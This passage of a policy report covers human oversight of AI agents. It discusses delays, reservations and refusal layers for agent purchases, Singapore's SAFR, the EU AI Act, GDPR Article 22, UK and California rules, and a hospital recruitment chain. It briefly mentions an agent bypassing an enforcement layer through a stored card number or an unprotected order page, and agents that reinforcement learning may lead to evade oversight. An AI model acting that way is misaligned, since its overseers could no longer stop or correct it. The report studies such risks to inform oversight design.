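A holding period, a delay between an agent's commitment and its effect, can give a late refusal time to work. Unlike a trading halt, it delays one order without stopping the others. The supplier might agree not to pack the gloves for two hours. But if the agent places the order at nine in the morning and the officer reads her summary at five, the delay will have ended before she can refuse, so the hospital has to base its length on when someone will check the order.

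The agent could also reserve the gloves first and confirm the purchase later. The supplier may charge for this because it can't sell reserved stock to anyone else. If 2% of orders are wrong, each wrong order costs €10,000, and the officer notices half of them in time, a reservation saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × €10,000 = €100 per order. It is worthwhile if the fee and the cost of the delay total less than €100.

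A hospital can't undo disclosing a patient's file, opening a sterile pack or giving a dose of a drug. Its officer has limited attention, so the hospital should prioritize asking her about these actions over asking about gloves that a supplier will take back.

### Enforcement, identity and shared logs

The separate software layer that Luo and Leon-Garcia propose would enforce a refusal even if the agent didn't cooperate. Their prototype demonstrates some of the mechanisms, but it doesn't show that they would work in a hospital. The layer also controls only what passes through it, so an agent that finds a stored card number or a supplier's unprotected order page can bypass it. The hospital has to close those routes as well.

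The supplier also needs to know who is refusing. If anyone could fake the hospital's refusal, a rival or a prankster could cancel a ward's glove order. An open mandate in AP2 must therefore identify the key that its agent will sign with. The key shows which agent signed, but that agent can still exceed its authority, so the supplier has to check the limits too.

Records help when the parties disagree afterwards. AP2 requires signed receipts, which together with the mandates can show what the officer approved and what the supplier accepted. It doesn't cover how long to keep them or how to settle a dispute. *DAAP* proposes a log that links each entry by hash to the one before, so anyone with an earlier copy can detect a deleted entry. If the hospital and the supplier both keep copies, neither can remove the refusal without the other being able to detect it. However, a log can't stop a delivery.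 If 800 unwanted cartons arrive, an accurate record mostly helps decide who pays to send them back.

### Singapore's safeguards for agents in finance

Banks need many of the same controls, and a mistaken payment can be harder to reverse than a mistaken order for gloves. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with a group of financial institutions and technology companies. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is aimed at agents that can act on their own, such as by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit.

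Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that SAFR relies on real-time safeguards because such agents often work too fast for people to step in. These safeguards keep agents within mandates, policies and risk limits that the institution has set in advance. Charltons Quantum describes a series of checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* adds that the framework covers when to bring in a person, how to authorise actions and what to record about each decision.

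Checking before execution is the right place to start, because an institution can refuse an action at that point without anyone else's help. Once a payment has reached another bank, the first bank has to ask that bank to return it. But SAFR is voluntary, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

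Changing an agent's mandate while the agent is working may be harder than checking the mandate. In the opinion article in The Business Times, the MongoDB executive recalls asking a senior banker if his bank could adjust an agent's mandate immediately when circumstances change. The banker said the question was difficult and the bank would have to study it further. A bank that can't change a mandate quickly probably can't revoke one quickly either. This is only one conversation, however, reported by someone whose company sells databases.

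### What organisations have deployed

The evidence that companies offer these tools is much stronger than the evidence that they use them to stop anything. Google said that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. That support doesn't show how many purchases now use signed mandates. AP2 is still at version 0.2, and its developers plan to continue standardising it in working groups at FIDO, an industry body best known for login standards.

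MCP is further along, but its use in companies can move a decision away from the person who works with the agent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a setup in which an administrator authorises a connection to an outside service once, and employees get access automatically when they first log in. This saves everyone time, but the officer may start work with an agent that can already reach a supplier's ordering system, even though nobody asked her. She can then refuse individual orders only if the hospital has switched on the prompts, which MCP recommends but does not require.

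Reid and colleagues found that companies still rarely connect agents across organisations on purpose. Few companies can therefore have tested whether a refusal in one organisation takes effect in another. A hospital could test this cheaply by arranging a trial order with each supplier, having the officer refuse it at different stages, and then ringing the warehouse to ask whether anyone has packed the gloves.

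## What the law requires of human involvement

Rules on human involvement mostly protect people whom a machine's output could harm or disadvantage, such as patients, borrowers and job applicants. The law rarely requires a hospital to let its purchasing officer refuse an AI agent's order of gloves, because the order isn't a decision about anyone. If the hospital uses a similar agent to screen nurses' job applications, several laws apply. The agent's legal status depends on what it does and whom it affects. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the same technology may summarise meetings under light transparency duties or screen CVs under the full rules for high-risk systems.

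| Rule | Who must involve a person | Where it applies | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's provider and the organisation that uses it | High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the decision | Automated decisions with significant effects on a person | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | The same | 5 February 2026 |
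| California's health insurance law | The insurer | Denials on grounds of medical necessity | 1 January 2025 |
| California's privacy regulations | The business that decides | Significant decisions, such as hiring and lending | 1 January 2027 |

### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. It is also high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

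Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Suppose the hospital buys a system that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. The system must enable its recruitment officer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
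- interpret a ranking correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The list describes what the officer must be able to do, but it does not require her to open a particular application or question a particular ranking.

Awareness of automation bias is probably the hardest requirement to design for. A provider could put a warning on every screen and claim to have met it, but the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment showed that people who know about a problem with a system don't necessarily correct for it.

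Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from a distance, usually by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a banned fan, and each of two guards recognises half of all false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 25% of false matches (0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 75%. But they compare the same two photographs, so a close lookalike will probably fool both. If they always make the same mistakes, together they catch only 50%, the same as one guard. Police, border and asylum authorities may skip the double check where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these settings.

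Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The hospital must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the system seems to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority requirement rules out an overseer who can only advise, but it doesn't clearly stop a manager from giving an overseer worse shifts after she uses her authority.

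Providers must build oversight measures into a system or specify them for the deployer, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a gap between the two articles leaves the deployer without a clear obligation to carry them out. A provider might specify that two people review every rejected applicant, and the hospital might assign one. There is a reasonable objection to this reading, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. A court could decide that the hospital needs the second reviewer, but the hospital can't be sure until a court rules.

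### Postponed dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also shows an August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which under the Act concerns systems already on the market. A public hospital with an old ranking system might therefore have longer to comply than a private one that buys a new system in 2028.

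According to the timeline, the European Commission must issue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. Companies need them because it is often unclear whether a system is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. They also give their own example of an agent that trains staff at work. It is high-risk if the employer counts as a vocational training institution, but the Act doesn't make clear whether it does.

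Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into requirements that engineers can follow. If a provider complies with a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, hadn't reached public consultation by early 2026, and the European standards bodies were aiming to complete the full set of standards by the end of the year. Slow progress on the standards was a main reason for postponing the law. Nannini and colleagues add that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents by early 2026.

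### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

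Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in a decision before it is made, because the decision is then not solely automated. If nobody does, but one of the exceptions covers the decision, a person usually has to be available afterwards to hear an objection.

Uber's European business had neither, according to the Dutch data protection authority, which fined the company in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, and the fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision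 Making* (2026) puts the penalty for the automated decisions at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. Uber has appealed, and Biçer's *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (2026) reports that the company calls the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in such decisions.

Uber's system both assessed drivers and suspended them. It is harder to identify which step is the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells that score to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely advised lenders, who made the decisions.

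The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would escape Article 22 and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

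A supplier's legal position can therefore depend on how its customers behave. If the recruitment officer hardly looks beyond the ranking, its supplier may be making the decision. But the Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. Even a high approval rate wouldn't show whether the officer deferred to the ranking or checked it, so the hospital would need better evidence, such as notes on what else she considered.

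### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026:

- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.
- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
- Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
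- Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

Most organisations may now automate a significant decision if they provide these safeguards. Previously, they had to fit it into one of the exceptions.

Draft guidance from March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains how the ICO would test human involvement. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

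These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so checking a sample isn't enough. If the recruitment officer reviews 50 of 1,000 automated rejections, the other 950 remain solely automated. Her review must also come before the hospital applies the decision. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designers finished their work before anyone applied for a job. The ICO's view of human involvement is therefore narrower than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful control, which allows people to exercise control in advance through a system's design.

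A person can still be the one deciding when software applies a simple rule that the person set in advance. The ICO's example is a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept and has software turn the others away. The shop made that decision, and the software only applies it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that automatically rejects applicants without a nursing licence has probably made a human decision, but a hospital that lets a model estimate which nurses will be reliable has not.

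The draft covers most of the conditions for having a real decision to make, but it doesn't specify how much time or attention a reviewer needs. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would surely fail, because nobody can consider the relevant data that quickly. It is much less clear whether 30 seconds is enough for a ten-page job application.

Organisations also have a reason to overstate what their reviewers do, because these rules don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support". It cites a survey of companies that use AI, where 84% said they checked automated outputs and 2% reported no oversight. Such answers are weak evidence that the checks work, given how few dangerous commands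 the human testers blocked in Anthropic's study.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions wasn't final as of mid-November 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May and that the ICO had planned to publish the final version in the summer. But the ICO's advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still calls the guidance "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, but it isn't expected to take effect before 2027.

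### California's rules on firing and insurance

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so the rules depend largely on the states. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire workers. Any such ban raises the question of whether a manager who confirms every dismissal the system proposes has taken part in the decision.

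California's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, including hiring and firing, to meet duties such as giving notice, unless a person is involved. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This test is close to the ICO's, and it also leaves open how long the review should take.

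Since January 2025, the state has barred health insurers from letting an AI system deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

The law took effect after the Cigna denials that ProPublica investigated, but those denials give a sense of how much work compliance might take. If a doctor had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. At roughly 350 working hours per doctor over two months, Cigna would have needed about 70 doctors doing nothing else. The insurer would have a strong reason to make each review as short as a court would accept. State insurance law also generally doesn't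 apply to Medicare Advantage plans, such as those in the UnitedHealth case, or to health plans that employers fund themselves.

### Human judgement over weapons

Military rules are looser about when a person must decide. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target, so a commander's judgement about when and where to use an autonomous weapon can be enough. Governments have discussed international rules for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and drafts since 2024 have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But the convention's expert group, whose mandate ran until the 2026 review conference, was only meant to formulate elements of a possible agreement by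 consensus. Any state could block that consensus, and even if the group had agreed, governments would still have had to negotiate a treaty. The 2026 talks therefore left no binding treaty in force that requires human control over autonomous weapons.

### Applying the rules to a chain of agents

Suppose 400 people apply for five nursing posts at a hospital. A recruitment platform's agent scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and an agent from a second company scores their references. The hospital's agent combines the two scores, invites the top 20 applicants to an interview and emails a rejection to the other 380. The recruitment officer then reads the 20 files carefully and chooses five nurses.

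Her choice looks like the decision, but 380 people lost their chance before she saw anything. For them, the decision seems to be the hospital agent's rejection, and nobody took part in it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the platform's score might also be a decision, if the hospital's agent draws strongly on it. Even the less important score can decide a case. Suppose the platform's score counts for 70% and the references for 30%, and applicants need 80 points for an interview. Someone with 90 from the platform and 50 for references gets

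0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78

and a rejection. With 60 for references, she would have had 81 and an interview. The Court of Justice dealt with one score and one lender, so it is unclear whether an output with a weight of 30% can count as a decision because it happened to be decisive for one person.

The ICO addressed such chains when it asked organisations for evidence about agents in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, and that human input at one point in it won't necessarily be meaningful. On this view, the officer's careful reading of 20 files doesn't provide meaningful human involvement in the decisions about the other 380 applicants. Reading their files too, at six minutes each, would take her 38 hours. The hospital could instead accept that the rejections are automated and provide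 the safeguards, although in the EU it would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

It is also unclear who the overseer is. Under the AI Act, each provider must design its high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and the hospital must assign someone competent to do so. But the hospital's officer sees only a number from the reference-checking agent and may have no way to stop it. If she halts the hospital's agent, the other two continue to score applicants. The way the companies define their products determines whether the three agents form one system with a single stop button or three systems with one each.

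Nannini and colleagues explain that a deployer becomes a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A hospital that takes a general office agent and has it rank nurses may therefore have to fulfil the design duties in Article 14 itself. The company that sells the agent can block such uses technically and forbid them by contract, or design the agent for the strictest rules it can foresee. The reference-checking company might claim an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The exemption doesn't cover profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so the company would have to argue that scoring references isn't profiling.

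Data protection law assigns responsibility to the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how a system uses personal data. Legal 500 reports that some AI developers told the ICO they were controllers only for the initial development, maintenance and security of their systems. The ICO replied that the concept is broad and may also cover a company that sets an agent's protocols, permissions or access controls. It also suggests registering every agent to an owner. A nurse whose application was rejected would then know whom to ask, but an owner with fifty agents may not have reviewed her application.

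Human review after a decision meets some legal requirements but not others. Under the ICO's draft, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person reviews it only afterwards, but that review can satisfy the separate duty to offer human intervention. Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act includes the power to "reverse" an output, so it covers later correction. A reversal does little for the applicant once the hospital has filled all five posts.

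Review after a decision also depends on people asking for it. If rejected applicants objected as rarely as UnitedHealth's patients allegedly appealed (0.2%), the hospital could expect fewer than one request from the 380. More might object if the rejection email explained how, but a right to contest would still leave most of the agent's mistakes uncorrected.

The ICO intends to clarify how the law applies to agents. Malcolm (2026), one of its executive directors, writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data* that guidance is due in spring 2027.

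### Too weak or impracticable

Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act is poorly suited to agents. They argue that Article 14 naively assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens, and that its actions can technically be stopped or reversed. An emergency shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. They also argue that the company that builds an agent often can't explain it to overseers, because the Act doesn't make the developer of the underlying model disclose enough.

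Their objection about shutdowns applies better to automatic triggers than to a button a person presses. Someone can press a button even if they didn't foresee the fault. Knight Capital lacked this kind of stop. The objection about rollbacks is stronger, because a hospital can't undo some actions, such as disclosing an applicant's health record.

Nannini and colleagues are more confident that companies can apply the Act to agents. They propose that a provider first list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Oversight could then vary by action, depending on signals such as the model's confidence and who is affected. Article 14 allows this because it requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk. But to the extent that the approach relies on the model's confidence, it would miss mistakes the model is confident about.

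They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace doesn't currently meet the Act's requirements. They warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may lead agents to evade oversight. Product safety law routinely keeps products off the market until their makers can show that they are safe, and it is hard to see why an agent that rejects job applicants should be treated more leniently because it can't yet comply.

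Some complaints that the law is impractical also exaggerate what it requires. Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, but none of the hiring, lending or insurance rules described above requires this. The UK rules and Article 22 concern significant decisions about people, and an agent may take hundreds of steps before it reaches one. The complaint is fairer when an organisation makes thousands of such decisions, as Cigna did. In the National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), lawyers also ask how an organisation can ensure lawful use of personal data if it has no "meaningful and real control" over what its agent collects. The ICO says an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", which makes the organisation responsible but doesn't explain how the hospital can comply.

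The view that the rules are too weak has better support. Providers of high-risk systems mostly assess their own compliance. The rules on hiring, lending and insurance set no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and they don't expressly require an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. These rules are therefore open to Green's objection that a promise of human review can make a flawed system look acceptable.

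The word "effectively" in Article 14 could still supply such a test. A court or a standard might require the provider of the ranking system to have recruiters use it on applications with known errors, and to report how many the recruiters found. Gardhouse and colleagues give little reason to expect this from the standards. They report that the accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but doesn't say how accurate a system has to be.
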